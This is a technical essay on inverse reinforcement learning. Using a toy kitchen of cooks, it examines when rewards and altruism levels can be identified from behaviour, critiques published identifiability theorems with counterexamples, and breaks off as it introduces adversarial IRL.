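The reward functions that fit Ada's policy are all related by potential shaping. To shape a reward function, choose a number φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose that only two states matter, "beside Ben" and "apart from Ben", and that γ = 0.9. Give "beside" a potential of 10 and "apart" a potential of 0. The middle column below shows what shaping adds to each move, and the last column shows what it adds if "beside" has a potential of −10 instead.

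| Move | Added when φ(beside) = 10 | Added when φ(beside) = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach Ben | +9 | −9 |
| Stay beside him | −1 | +1 |
| Leave him | −10 | +10 |
| Stay apart | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, Ada seems to love approaching Ben and hate leaving him, yet the additions don't affect what she should do. If she approaches and stays for ever, she gains 9 at once and then loses 1 at every later step, and the discounted losses (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) add up to 9. If she approaches and leaves at the next step, she gains 9 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both plans total 0, the same as staying apart. If she starts beside Ben, the additions total −10 for every plan. In general, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so shaping changes the value of every plan from state s by −φ(s). The values of all the actions available in s shift by the same amount, so both optimal and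 noisy choices stay the same.

The learned numbers therefore don't show a taste for company, since the last column has the opposite signs and fits the same behaviour. Shaping can also hide a real taste. Suppose Ada enjoys company and gets 1 for every step that she begins beside Ben. Adding the middle column gives her 0 for staying with him, 9 for approaching and −9 for leaving. An observer who found these numbers might conclude that she is indifferent to Ben's company but enjoys approaching him and dislikes leaving.

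These descriptions make the same predictions as long as the kitchen doesn't change, but Rawat and Rust warn that their predictions differ when the consequences of actions change. Suppose Ada doesn't care about company, but an observer has learned the middle column as a reward for actions, with 9 for stepping towards Ben. Then someone waxes the floor, and a step towards him succeeds only half the time. A correct shaping term for that step would now average 4.5, but the learned reward is still 9. The extra 4.5 doesn't cancel out, so the learned reward function predicts that Ada will keep trying to reach Ben, as if she enjoyed each attempt.

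### Watching the same tastes under different conditions

A change in conditions that exposes a wrong reward function can also help an observer rule it out. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant by watching an agent with the same rewards act under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The constant remains unknown because adding 1 to every reward improves every plan equally, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

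Suppose again that Ada is indifferent to company and that the observer has wrongly settled on the middle column. The observer now watches her with a second discount factor, γ = 0.5. Under the middle column, approaching Ben and staying is worth 9 − (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 8, while staying apart is worth 0, so she should go straight to him. She shows no preference, so the observer can discard the middle column, even though it fitted her behaviour perfectly when she was more patient.

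Cao and colleagues state their condition in a form that is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test on a matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities. For n states and two agents with the same rewards, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if that matrix has rank 2n − 1. When the agents differ only in their discount factors, the test can be described by giving each state a score. Suppose that, from any given state, the expected score of the next state is the same whatever Ada does. If this is possible only when all the scores are equal, her rewards are identifiable up to a constant. In the two-state example, Ada can always choose whether to be beside Ben at the next step, so the two scores must be equal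 and her rewards are identifiable up to a constant.

Some experiments with people come close to this design. In a repeated game, the chance that play continues works like a discount factor, and a known last round sets it to 0. Reuben and Suetens asked the same people what they would do if the game were ending and if it were continuing, so in effect they observed them under two discount factors. With γ = 0, Q is the immediate reward, so differences in reward between actions can be inferred directly from the choices.

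The mathematics applies only if the rewards stay the same while the conditions change and the agents choose by the noisy rule with a known precision. An observer who compares an impatient cook with a patient one, for example, must assume that they have the same tastes. Real observers also have to estimate the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in those estimates can change the rank of the matrix, so a test that uses them may mislead.

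In some settings, the reward function can't be identified however many environments we observe. Suppose whether tonight is busy depends only on whether last night was. Rolland and colleagues call a variable like this *exogenous*, and prove that when one is present, no number of agents is enough to identify the reward function. Ada might love busy evenings or dread them, but she can't change how likely they are, so her feelings about them don't affect her choices.

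The same reasoning applies to concern for others. If Ada can't affect Ben's mood, her behaviour won't reveal whether she is glad when he is happy, because her concern can affect her actions only where those actions affect him. Even unlimited observations of a kitchen where each cook works alone could therefore contain no evidence about altruism.

An observer doesn't always need to recover the reward function exactly. They can predict Ada's behaviour without knowing how she feels about busy evenings, until she is allowed to choose her shifts. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour in some environments is enough to train an optimal agent for a new one, even when the reward function remains ambiguous. They also show that the problem gets easier if the observer assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of a few known features, such as dishes delivered and steps walked, because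 there are then only a few weights to find. However, if Ada cares about something missing from the list, the method can represent it only through the listed features.

Economists often make another assumption by fixing the reward for one action in each state. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a serial story to zero and measured the rewards of reading on relative to that. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, and this assumption supplies it. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly. In the kitchen, an observer who fixes the reward for staying put at 0 in both states will mistake a cook who enjoys company for the one who only enjoys arriving.

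### Preferences, beliefs and patience together

So far the observer has known how Ada thinks the kitchen works and how much she discounts the future. Rawat and Rust ask whether behaviour could reveal these along with her rewards, and conclude that it can't without further restrictions. In a kitchen with 3,420 states and five actions, a full description of what she expects each action to do in each state has about 58 million entries, while her policy supplies only 13,680 numbers. Most of the transitions it covers are impossible in practice, but an observer who excludes them is assuming that Ada knows this.

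Economists usually specify an agent's beliefs by assuming rational expectations, as they did in the bargaining games. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that IRL methods that never estimate transition probabilities also rely on it. Those methods learn directly from records of what followed each action, so they assume the agent expected what usually happened.

Researchers can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game. Anderson and colleagues set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. They could then infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, and they attributed suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

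A cook's motives are much less obvious than a tennis player's. An observer who wants to know whether Ada cares about Ben can't start by assuming what her rewards are, and is often also unsure what she believes about Ben. Asking her about her beliefs, as Bellemare and colleagues did with their proposers, adds information that her actions alone don't contain.

### When the observer doesn't know how the agent decides

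The results above all assume that the observer knows how Ada pursues her rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They represent a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

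Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits every policy. For any R, there is a planner that ignores rewards and simply does what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe several extreme explanations that always work. Applied to Ada, they are:

- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- All she wants, at each moment, is to do exactly what she does.
- All she wants is to avoid doing what she does, and she always picks the action she likes least.

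Any sensible explanation of behaviour has an exact opposite that fits the same observations. If Ada's behaviour fits a cook who cares about Ben and plans well, it also fits one who wants to harm him but plans so badly that she reliably picks the actions that help him. Observing her in a different kitchen won't distinguish the two, because the second cook's planning would be just as perverse there. This ambiguity is harder to remove than potential shaping, which a second environment can often resolve.

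A helper who acts on the wrong explanation could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Whatever policy the helper follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest that any policy could have. The observer hasn't ruled out any reward function, so that one could be correct.

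Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these perverse-seeming ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that contains Ada's planner and rewards can produce her policy by applying the planner to the rewards. Adding the instruction "do this, whatever the rewards" takes only a little more code, so in any reasonable programming language the extreme explanations are close to the shortest available. The reversed explanation is about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs.

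They then argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer. It would have to specify each of a person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between people and cultures, and even when the same person is asked twice. Centuries of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

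This second step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and I don't think their reasons establish it. An explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that works. A century of tide tables fills many pages, and the shortest program that prints them may well calculate the movements of the moon. Similarly, the shortest program that reproduces everything Ada does might represent what she wants and what she tends to forget. A small difference in length can also make a large difference in probability. If each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability, as in the usual formal version of Occam's razor, an explanation ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely.

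The argument about reversed motives is harder to answer. A program that finds the largest number is as short as one that finds the smallest, so there is little reason to expect the true explanation to be consistently shorter than its opposite. Confusing the two is an especially serious error when trying to tell kindness from hostility.

### Would modest assumptions be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that some minimal assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They note that people routinely judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and that these judgments often agree, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

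A weak assumption is enough to exclude the reversed explanation. The noisy rule depends on β × Q, which is unchanged if both β and Q change sign. Requiring β to be at least 0 means assuming only that people are no worse than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the cook who reliably helps Ben while trying to harm him.

With a slightly stronger assumption, an observer can even measure altruism without knowing β. Suppose Ada chooses the better of two actions more than half the time. In an anonymous last round, helping costs her 1 and gives Ben b, so helping is better for her when λb exceeds 1. If she usually helps when b = 2 but usually refuses when b = 1, λ must be between 0.5 and 1. By trying more values of b, the observer could find the value at which she helps exactly half the time, where λ = 1/b.

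This works as long as her mistakes don't systematically favour one action. Suppose that λ = 0.5 and β = 1, but Ada is so busy that she notices Ben's need only 60% of the time, and she never helps when she doesn't notice. She then helps half the time overall when b is about 5.2, because at that value she helps 83% of the time when she does notice. The observer expects her to help half the time when b = 1/λ, so they infer that λ is 0.19. More data would only make them more confident in this estimate, which makes a fairly caring cook look nearly indifferent.

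*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption in another way, by considering an agent who is still learning how to get what it wants. In one version, the agent has "no regret", meaning that over time its average reward catches up with what the best fixed way of acting would have earned. In the other, its behaviour gradually approaches the noisy choice rule. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. An observer can therefore sometimes infer preferences without assuming that the agent is competent from the start. But both versions assume that the agent's mistakes matter less over time, which isn't true of some human biases.

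*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that observers can learn far more from limited evidence than researchers commonly suppose, because a person's values are connected. If Miriam doesn't want flu and believes that a vaccine would help prevent it, we can infer that she will value being vaccinated, even if we have never seen her make that choice. This kind of reasoning could extend what an observer already knows, but it depends on people pursuing their ends sensibly. It is also less useful when the ends are in dispute, because the same action can be a sensible way to pursue different ends, as when passing an onion would both make Ben happy and help to get clean pans.

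Armstrong and Mindermann are right that observations need to be combined with assumptions about how people decide. But their proof concerns an observer who assumes nothing, and modest assumptions rule out the most alarming explanations of behaviour. The remaining danger is that a seemingly modest assumption, such as that mistakes are unbiased, is false for the person being observed.

### When the other cook is an agent too

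If Ben also has rewards of his own and responds to Ada, an observer who sees how both cooks behave can look for every pair of reward functions that would make each cook's policy a suitable response to the other's. These pairs form the *feasible reward set*. If the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, the set always includes zero rewards for both cooks, since neither could then gain by changing policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis credit Freihaut and Ramponi with describing the feasible set for games, but note that this work did not establish when the rewards can be identified.

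*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) shows what noisy choice adds in a simple game where one player commits to a policy and the other responds. The responder's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each of its actions, weighted by how often the first player takes each of their own actions. Suppose Ben washes Ada's pans on a random half of evenings, and she must decide whether to help him before she knows what he will do tonight. If β = 1 and she helps 73% of the time, helping must be worth 1 more to her on average than not helping, but very different rewards would give the same average difference.

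| Helping is worth, if Ben washes | If he doesn't | She helps now | She would help if he always washed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 73% | 73% |
| +4 | −2 | 73% | 98% |
| −2 | +4 | 73% | 12% |

The cook in the first row helps regardless of what Ben does, while the one in the second row likes to help only if Ben does his share. The third prefers to help on evenings when he falls behind. All three are in the feasible set, and observing more evenings would not rule any of them out if Ben keeps behaving the same way, so Bergerault and colleagues propose choosing the first player's policy to elicit informative responses.

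### Is a quantal response equilibrium unique?

Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the QRE as unique, which would remove any doubt about which equilibrium the observer is seeing. The cooks who need to agree on a side to pass each other are a counterexample if they choose precisely enough. To calculate how precisely, suppose each gets 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. If Ben keeps left with probability q, left is worth 2q − 1 more to Ada than right, and the same holds for Ben with the roles swapped.

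With β = 1, the only solution is for both cooks to keep left half the time. With β = 3, there are three solutions: both keep left 93% of the time, both keep left 7% of the time, or both keep left half the time. The extra solutions appear once β is greater than 2. Some of the confusion may come from the fact, which Bergerault and colleagues point out, that an agent has exactly one noisy best response to a partner whose policy is fixed. When both agents are responding to each other, more than one pair of policies can be a solution.

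The mistake does limited harm to an observer who starts from what the cooks did. If both keep left 93% of the time, the observer can use Ben's actual policy to calculate Ada's gain from matching him, without knowing what other equilibria exist. Villin and Dimitrakakis's identification results also start from observed policies, so they don't appear to depend on the equilibrium being unique. The mistake matters more to an observer who has to predict behaviour from rewards, because they can't tell from the rewards which side the cooks will choose.

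Pooling data from groups with different conventions can also hide people's preferences. Suppose half of a restaurant chain's kitchens keep left and half keep right, and an observer pools the records as if every cook followed one policy. Each cook then appears to keep left half the time. Neither side is better against a partner who does that, so the pooled rates would fit cooks who hate collisions as well as cooks who don't mind them. Analysing one kitchen at a time would have revealed how much the cooks cared about avoiding collisions.

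### Could any behaviour contradict the model?

An assumption about how people choose is testable only if some behaviour would contradict it. Suppose an experimenter assumes that Ada cares only about money, and that helping costs her 1 and gains her nothing. The noisy rule then predicts that she will help less than half the time, or exactly half if β = 0, so a rate of 75% would refute the assumptions.

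A QRE can use other forms of noise, however. In the economic interpretation, choices look random because Ada has passing feelings that the observer can't see. Suppose these feelings add 4 to the value of helping on three evenings out of four and subtract 12 on the fourth. They average zero, so they aren't a lasting taste for helping. Yet helping is worth −1 + 4 = 3 to a selfish cook on those three evenings, so she would help 75% of the time.

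The same trick can produce any rate between 0% and 100%, whatever the payoffs. It also works for both cooks at once, because the observer can choose feelings for Ada that match her behaviour, given what Ben really does, and then do the same for Ben. So if the noise can take any form, every pattern in which both cooks sometimes take each action is a QRE of every such game. A good fit would then be no evidence that the cooks are selfish or that they are in equilibrium.

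Restricting the noise makes the model testable again. If the feelings have to favour both actions equally, Ada must choose the better action at least half the time. If they can take any form but must stay the same from one game to the next, Ada shouldn't help more when helping means giving up more and Ben's behaviour stays the same. The familiar exponential formula is much stricter than either restriction. But an observer who also leaves Ada's rewards open loses much of that strictness, because every rate of helping in a single situation fits some reward.

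### Splitting a reward into self-interest and concern

Suppose the observer has overcome these difficulties and knows exactly how much each cook gains in total from every action. These totals include any concern the cooks have for each other, and the observer wants to separate it out. The table of Ada's possible motives for passing an onion showed that a single act isn't enough for this.

Whole reward functions aren't enough either. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total reward functions of Ada and Ben, and λ₁ and λ₂ their altruism levels. Ada's intrinsic reward function is then

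r₁ = (R₁ − λ₁R₂) / (1 − λ₁λ₂)

and Ben's has the same form with the labels swapped. Unless λ₁λ₂ = 1, the observer can choose any two altruism levels and find intrinsic rewards to go with them. Even complete knowledge of what two agents are maximising can't show how much they care about each other, unless something restricts what their intrinsic rewards can be. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, and combine this with observations of the same agents in different groups.

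## Can watching agents with different partners separate altruism from intrinsic reward?

Villin and Dimitrakakis (AAMAS 2026) try to separate altruism from intrinsic reward by adding a third cook. If Ada works some shifts with Ben and others with Cleo, her own tastes and her altruism level stay the same while the person she might care about changes. They claim that three pairings can be enough to recover everyone's altruism level exactly. That claim is too strong as stated, but changing partners does provide information that a single pair can't.

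### The altruism scale

In a group of n agents, the *effective reward* of agent i, meaning what it actually maximises, is

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ rₖ(s, aₖ), where the sum runs over the other agents k in the group.

Dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average, so at λ = 1 Ada weighs her colleagues' average reward as heavily as her own. If λ = ½ and a shift is worth 2 to Ada and 6 to Ben, her effective reward is 2 + ½ × 6 = 5.

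Villin and Dimitrakakis take λ from Jack Sawyer's 1966 altruism scale. Sawyer used it to describe competitive, individualistic and cooperative people, and psychologists still use these categories. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a business school's guide to a 24-choice questionnaire, defines a competitive person as maximising their own outcome minus the other person's, an individualist as maximising their own, and a cooperator as maximising the sum of the two. With two people, these categories correspond to λ = −1, 0 and 1. The questionnaire also has an "altruistic" category for people who maximise only the other person's outcome. No finite λ represents them, because Ada always gives her own reward a weight of 1.

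If both cooks have λ = −1, Ada maximises r_A − r_B and Ben maximises r_B − r_A, so their effective rewards sum to zero and the game is *zero-sum*. The game is also zero-sum in larger groups when everyone has λ = −1, because each agent gives its own intrinsic reward a weight of 1 and the n − 1 others each give it a weight of −1/(n − 1), so the weights sum to zero. The game is fully cooperative when everyone has λ = n − 1, because they all maximise the total intrinsic reward. That means λ = 1 in a pair but λ = 2 in a team of three, where a cook with λ = 1 gives each colleague's reward half the weight of her own.

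### Where altruism shows in behaviour

At a quantal response equilibrium, the noisy choice rule implies that

(1/β) log πᵢ(a | s) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)

Here Qᵢ averages over what the others might do, and Vᵢ(s) is the total the agent can expect from state s onwards, including the value it places on variety. Writing out Qᵢ gives the equation on which all of Villin and Dimitrakakis's results rest:

(1/β) log πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + λᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ r̄ₖ(s) + γ Σ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

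r̄ₖ(s) is agent k's average intrinsic reward in state s under its policy. Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next if agent i chooses a and the others follow their usual policies. The terms on the right-hand side are, in order, the agent's own reward, its weighted concern for the others, the discounted value of the next state, and the value of the current state.

The second term is the same for every action, because Ada's choice can't affect what Ben gains at that moment. The term cancels when the observer compares two of her actions, so λ can affect her choices only through the states that follow.

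If there is only one state, λ therefore has no effect. Suppose Ada repeatedly chooses between an action worth 1 to her and one worth 0, while her partner gets 0.5 on average whatever she does. With β = 1, she picks the better action 73% of the time if λ = 0. If λ = 5, her concern for her partner adds 2.5 to the value of each action, so she still picks the better one 73% of the time.

Passing an onion can still count as a kind act because, as Villin and Dimitrakakis point out, any interaction between the agents can become part of the state. Passing the onion then leads to a state in which Ben has it, and he benefits one step later. If passing lowers Ada's reward by 1 now and raises Ben's by 3 at the next step, and nothing else changes, her log-odds of passing are 3γλ − 1 when β = 1. With γ = 0.9 that is 2.7λ − 1, close to the 3λ − 1 she would have if he benefited at once.

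### What one pair leaves open

Villin and Dimitrakakis begin with an observer who already knows every agent's altruism level and watches a single group. They state in Proposition 1 that the observer can identify intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping, as with a single agent, except that the probability of each next state also depends on the other agents' behaviour.

When the cooks care about each other, the proposition gives the right amount of freedom but describes its form slightly incorrectly. If the observer reshapes Ben's reward, Ada's effective reward changes by λ times the average change in his. That average depends on what Ada usually does in the state, whereas a shaping term for her would have to depend on the action she is choosing. Her predicted behaviour would therefore change unless the observer also corrected her own reward in each state. With those corrections, one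 number per state remains free for each cook. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen, the two chefs' policies supply 27,360 numbers, while their intrinsic rewards contain 34,200.

If the observer doesn't know the altruism levels either, watching one pair reveals nothing about them. Suppose Ada cares about Ben, but the observer assumes she doesn't. The observer can explain her behaviour just as well by giving her a personal taste for each state, equal to λ times what Ben gains there, and then adjusting Ben's tastes to match. If Ada wants Ben to have an onion for his sake, the observer can instead assume that she likes kitchens in which he has one. Requiring her intrinsic reward to depend only on the state and her own action doesn't prevent this, because the state includes whether Ben has an onion.

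### Changing partners

Watching an agent in a second environment can rule out wrong reward functions, and for Ada a new partner is a new environment. Cleo stands in different places and picks up different things, so the same action by Ada tends to lead somewhere else. To use this, Villin and Dimitrakakis borrow the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. For each action a, let T_a be the table of transition probabilities when Ada chooses a alongside Ben, and T′_a the same table alongside Cleo. With I as the identity matrix, the condition is that the stacked matrix with one block of rows

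( I − γT_a , I − γT′_a )

for each action must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

The matrix has 2|S| columns because the observer can adjust Ada's expected total in each state separately for shifts with Ben and with Cleo. The observer cannot detect an adjustment if it implies the same change in her reward function with both partners. Adding the same constant in every state with both partners always meets this condition, and a rank of 2|S| − 1 means that no other adjustment does. In the simulated kitchen, the matrix would have 6,840 columns and 17,100 rows.

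The condition is easier to see in a smaller kitchen that is either tidy or messy at the start of each shift. Two cooks work each shift, and each either cleans or doesn't. The next shift starts tidy with probability 0.1 if neither cleans, 0.7 if one does and 0.9 if both do. Ada's cleaning raises the chance of a tidy kitchen by 0.6 if her partner doesn't clean, but by only 0.2 if her partner does. The matrix has four columns, so the condition requires its rank to be 3. If the cooks' habits are the same in both states, the rank is 3 whenever Ben and Cleo clean at different rates alongside Ada. Villin and Dimitrakakis explain that, in general, the groups have to behave in meaningfully different ways.

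Their results build up from there:

- **Corollary 1.** If the observer knows the altruism levels and sees agent i in two groups, the observer can recover rᵢ up to a shift in each state, rᵢ(s, a) + δ(s), if and only if the rank condition holds. If λᵢ = 0, only a constant remains unknown. Otherwise, uncertainty about the others' rewards carries over into agent i's.
- **Corollary 2.** If every agent appears in two groups and the condition holds for each of them, the observer can recover all the intrinsic rewards up to constants.
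- **Theorem 1.** Under the same condition, an observer who doesn't know the altruism levels can recover them exactly, along with the intrinsic rewards up to constants.

Three groups of n are enough for the theorem when there are n + 1 agents. The groups {1, …, n}, {2, …, n + 1} and {1, 3, …, n + 1} include every agent at least twice. When n = 2, these are the three pairings of Ada, Ben and Cleo. A manager with six cooks and five places on each shift would also need only three line-ups.

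To prove the theorem, Villin and Dimitrakakis suppose that the observer gets Ada's altruism level wrong by some amount δ, and ask whether a second error could hide the first. Adjusting Ada's expected totals would not work, because the rank condition lets them change only by a constant, while the error varies from state to state. Changing Ada's own tastes would not work either, because the same change would have to work with both partners, who behave differently. The remaining option is to rescale the partners' tastes by λ/(λ + δ), which would leave her concern for them the same but change how the partners themselves should behave. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that no combination of these adjustments can hide the error.

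### Does the theorem hold?

The game with one state is an exception to the theorem. Its matrix has two columns and rank 1, which equals 2|S| − 1, so the rank condition holds for any set of partners. Yet Ada behaves identically at λ = 0 and λ = 5. The proof assumes that the effects of an error in λ vary between states, but they don't when the others' expected rewards are the same in every state. The theorem therefore also requires those expected rewards to vary between states. Most kitchens easily meet this requirement, but it excludes every one-shot game repeated without memory, including many of the simplest laboratory games.

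A second exception affects Corollary 2, where the observer knows the altruism levels. Suppose all three cooks have λ = −1. Ada's effective reward with Ben is then r_A − r_B, and every other pair likewise cares only about the difference between their rewards. If a tidy kitchen became worth 100 more to every cook, nobody would behave differently, so the observer can't tell whether they all love tidiness or all hate it. The corollary fails because adding 100 in the tidy state alone isn't a constant shift.

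Rolland and colleagues proved their rank condition for an agent whose reward function is the same in two environments. Ada's intrinsic reward stays the same when she switches partners, but if she cares about them, her effective reward changes, because it includes λ times Ben's rewards on one shift and λ times Cleo's on the next. The rank condition alone therefore doesn't guarantee that only constants remain undetermined.

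The proof also tests the three adjustments separately, which leaves open whether several errors could hide one another. In the tidy kitchen they can. Suppose that a tidy kitchen is worth something to each cook, a messy one is worth nothing, and cleaning is free. Here are two sets of motives for the same three people:

| Cook | First account: value of a tidy kitchen | First account: λ | Second account: value of a tidy kitchen | Second account: λ |
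|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | ½ | 6 | −½ |
| Ben | 6 | −½ | 2 | ½ |
| Cleo | 3 | ¼ | 5 | −¼ |

When Ada works with Ben, her effective reward for a tidy kitchen is 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 in the first account and 6 − ½ × 2 = 5 in the second. Ben's is also 5 in both. In both accounts, Ada and Cleo each have an effective reward of 3.5 when they work together, and Ben and Cleo each have 4.5. Since the two accounts give the same effective rewards in every pairing, they also give the same behaviour. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, Ada and Ben each clean 78% of the time when they work together, Ada and Cleo 73%, and Ben and Cleo 77%. Every cook works with two partners who clean at different rates, so the rank condition holds for all three.

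Both accounts explain why Ada cleans more with Ben than with Cleo. In the first, Ben enjoys a tidy kitchen more than Cleo does, and Ada is glad for him. In the second, Ben enjoys it less than Cleo does, and Ada resents her colleagues' pleasure, so she is more willing to clean with him. Even unlimited observation of these pairings wouldn't show which account is true, so the theorem is wrong as stated. Confusing the two accounts is an especially serious error because it reverses the sign of everybody's altruism.

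The same problem arises with less convenient numbers. If tidiness is worth 1, 2 and 4 to the three cooks and their altruism levels are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, then levels of about −0.42, −0.22 and 0.98 fit equally well if the values for tidiness change too. This happens because the cooks' tastes differ only in strength, so a change in λ can look like a change in how much somebody wants tidiness. Such tastes are common among people who share a benefit, such as flatmates with one kitchen or neighbours with one park, and observers often want to measure altruism in these groups.

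When the cooks want different kinds of things, it is much harder to construct a second explanation of their behaviour. If the simulated chef who enjoys delivering starts to favour states where cooking is about to happen, but only when working with the one who enjoys cooking, a stronger taste for delivering can't explain the change. The three pairings also produce six policies, which supply 82,080 numbers to determine 51,300 intrinsic rewards and three altruism levels. Having more numbers than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but it suggests that there usually is one when tastes are varied. In the simulations, which generate varied tastes, the estimates of both intrinsic rewards and altruism levels became much more accurate with several groups.

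The rank condition can also be stricter than necessary for recovering λ, contrary to the theorem's "only if". Suppose three pairings in some kitchen reveal λ, how much Ada cares about her colleagues. Someone then adds an exogenous variable, such as a radio that plays jazz or pop at random and affects nothing else. The condition now fails, because Ada's behaviour can't show whether she prefers jazz. But an observer can still recover λ by ignoring the radio, so learning λ doesn't always require learning everything Ada likes.

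### What the agents must know

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. This is reasonable for old colleagues, but the method also needs people to work with different partners, and people often know new partners less well.

In the tidy kitchen, Ada can care about Ben and still look spiteful if she misunderstands his tastes. Suppose that tidiness is worth 2 to Ada, 6 to Ben and 3 to Cleo, that Ada's λ is ½, and that the observer already knows Ben's and Cleo's values. Ada hasn't noticed that Ben cares about tidiness, so her effective reward is 2 with Ben and 3.5 with Cleo. She therefore seems to value a tidy kitchen less when her partner values it more. An observer who assumes that she knows Ben's tastes will infer that λ = −½ and that tidiness is worth 5 to her, which fits both pairings exactly.

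### Is altruism the same toward everyone?

The model gives Ada a single λ for all her partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis justify this as a way to capture general social tendencies, and say that it could be relaxed. But the comparison between partners relies on this assumption. If λ can change with the partner, the observer needs a separate altruism level for each pairing, and in the tidy kitchen any set of tastes would fit as long as each cook puts some value on tidiness.

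An observer who assumes a single λ can also be badly wrong when an agent has favourites. Suppose Ben's and Cleo's values are still 6 and 3, tidiness is worth 2 to Ada, and she is indifferent to Ben (λ = 0) but cares about Cleo as much as herself (λ = 1). Her effective reward is then 2 with Ben and 5 with Cleo. The only single λ that fits is −1, with a tidy kitchen worth 8 to her. The observer would conclude that Ada is a pure competitor, although she wishes neither colleague harm and cares a great deal about one of them.

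Some evidence suggests that people's concern for others varies in this way. The second movers in Reuben and Suetens's experiment were kinder to partners who had just cooperated, so their altruism seemed to depend on whom they were dealing with. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, a psychology manuscript, reports only moderate agreement between two widely used measures of the weight people put on their own and others' outcomes. In one, people choose between a prosocial, an individualistic and a competitive option, and in the other they move along a slider between such orientations. If a person had one stable λ and both measures captured it well, the measures should agree more closely. The disagreement could also come from faults in the measures, so it doesn't prove that λ changes. Concern for others may also not be a simple weighted sum of outcomes, as when people dislike inequality.

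### Precision and settled play

The theorem assumes that β is known and that all the agents share it. If β is shared but unknown, this matters little in principle. Doubling β and halving every agent's rewards leaves their behaviour unchanged, and λ stays the same because it measures one reward relative to another.

Differences in β between people are more serious. Suppose Ada chooses twice as precisely as her two colleagues, but the observer assumes that all three are equally precise. Ada's own rewards and her concern for her colleagues then both look twice as large as they are. The observer measures the colleagues' own rewards correctly, so Ada's λ comes out at double its true value. Her colleagues' λ for Ada comes out at half its true value, because the observer has doubled her rewards. Economists have long struggled to compare how much something is worth to two different people, and here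 the comparison depends entirely on assuming that they are equally precise.

The theorem also holds only if the agents are at a QRE in every group, but a cook who has just moved from Ben to Cleo may go on acting as if Ben were still there. An observer who included those first shifts would treat her old habits as a response to Cleo and could misread both her tastes and her altruism. Waiting for each pair to settle would help, though their feelings about each other may change in the meantime. One of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two algorithms does not strictly require equilibrium and treats rewards as more plausible the closer the observed behaviour is to a good response under them.

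Even in a settled group, the model accounts for favours only if the state records them. Ben's replies to Ada are part of her transition probabilities, so if the state includes "Ada helped earlier" and Ben washes her pans in that state, the equation includes her clean pans as a future gain. The simulated kitchen's state contains only the chefs' positions, what they are carrying and whether the pot is ready. Real cooks remember who helped them last week. If an observer used such a state to describe them, the transition probabilities would omit Ada's expectation of a return favour, and the method would have to attribute her help to her tastes or her altruism. Ben might repay favours while Cleo doesn't, and Ada would then help him more for purely strategic reasons. Her behaviour would change with her partner, which is the pattern the method uses to measure how much she cares.

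## How well do algorithms recover these motives in simulated games?

An observer with a finite record of what the cooks did needs an algorithm to infer their rewards from it. Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated agents, because they can set the agents' rewards and altruism levels and then check the algorithms' estimates against them. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so every algorithm needs a way to choose among them.

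### Adversarial IRL

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models against each other for each agent. An imitator chooses actions, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given action came from the real agent. For Ada, this estimate has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

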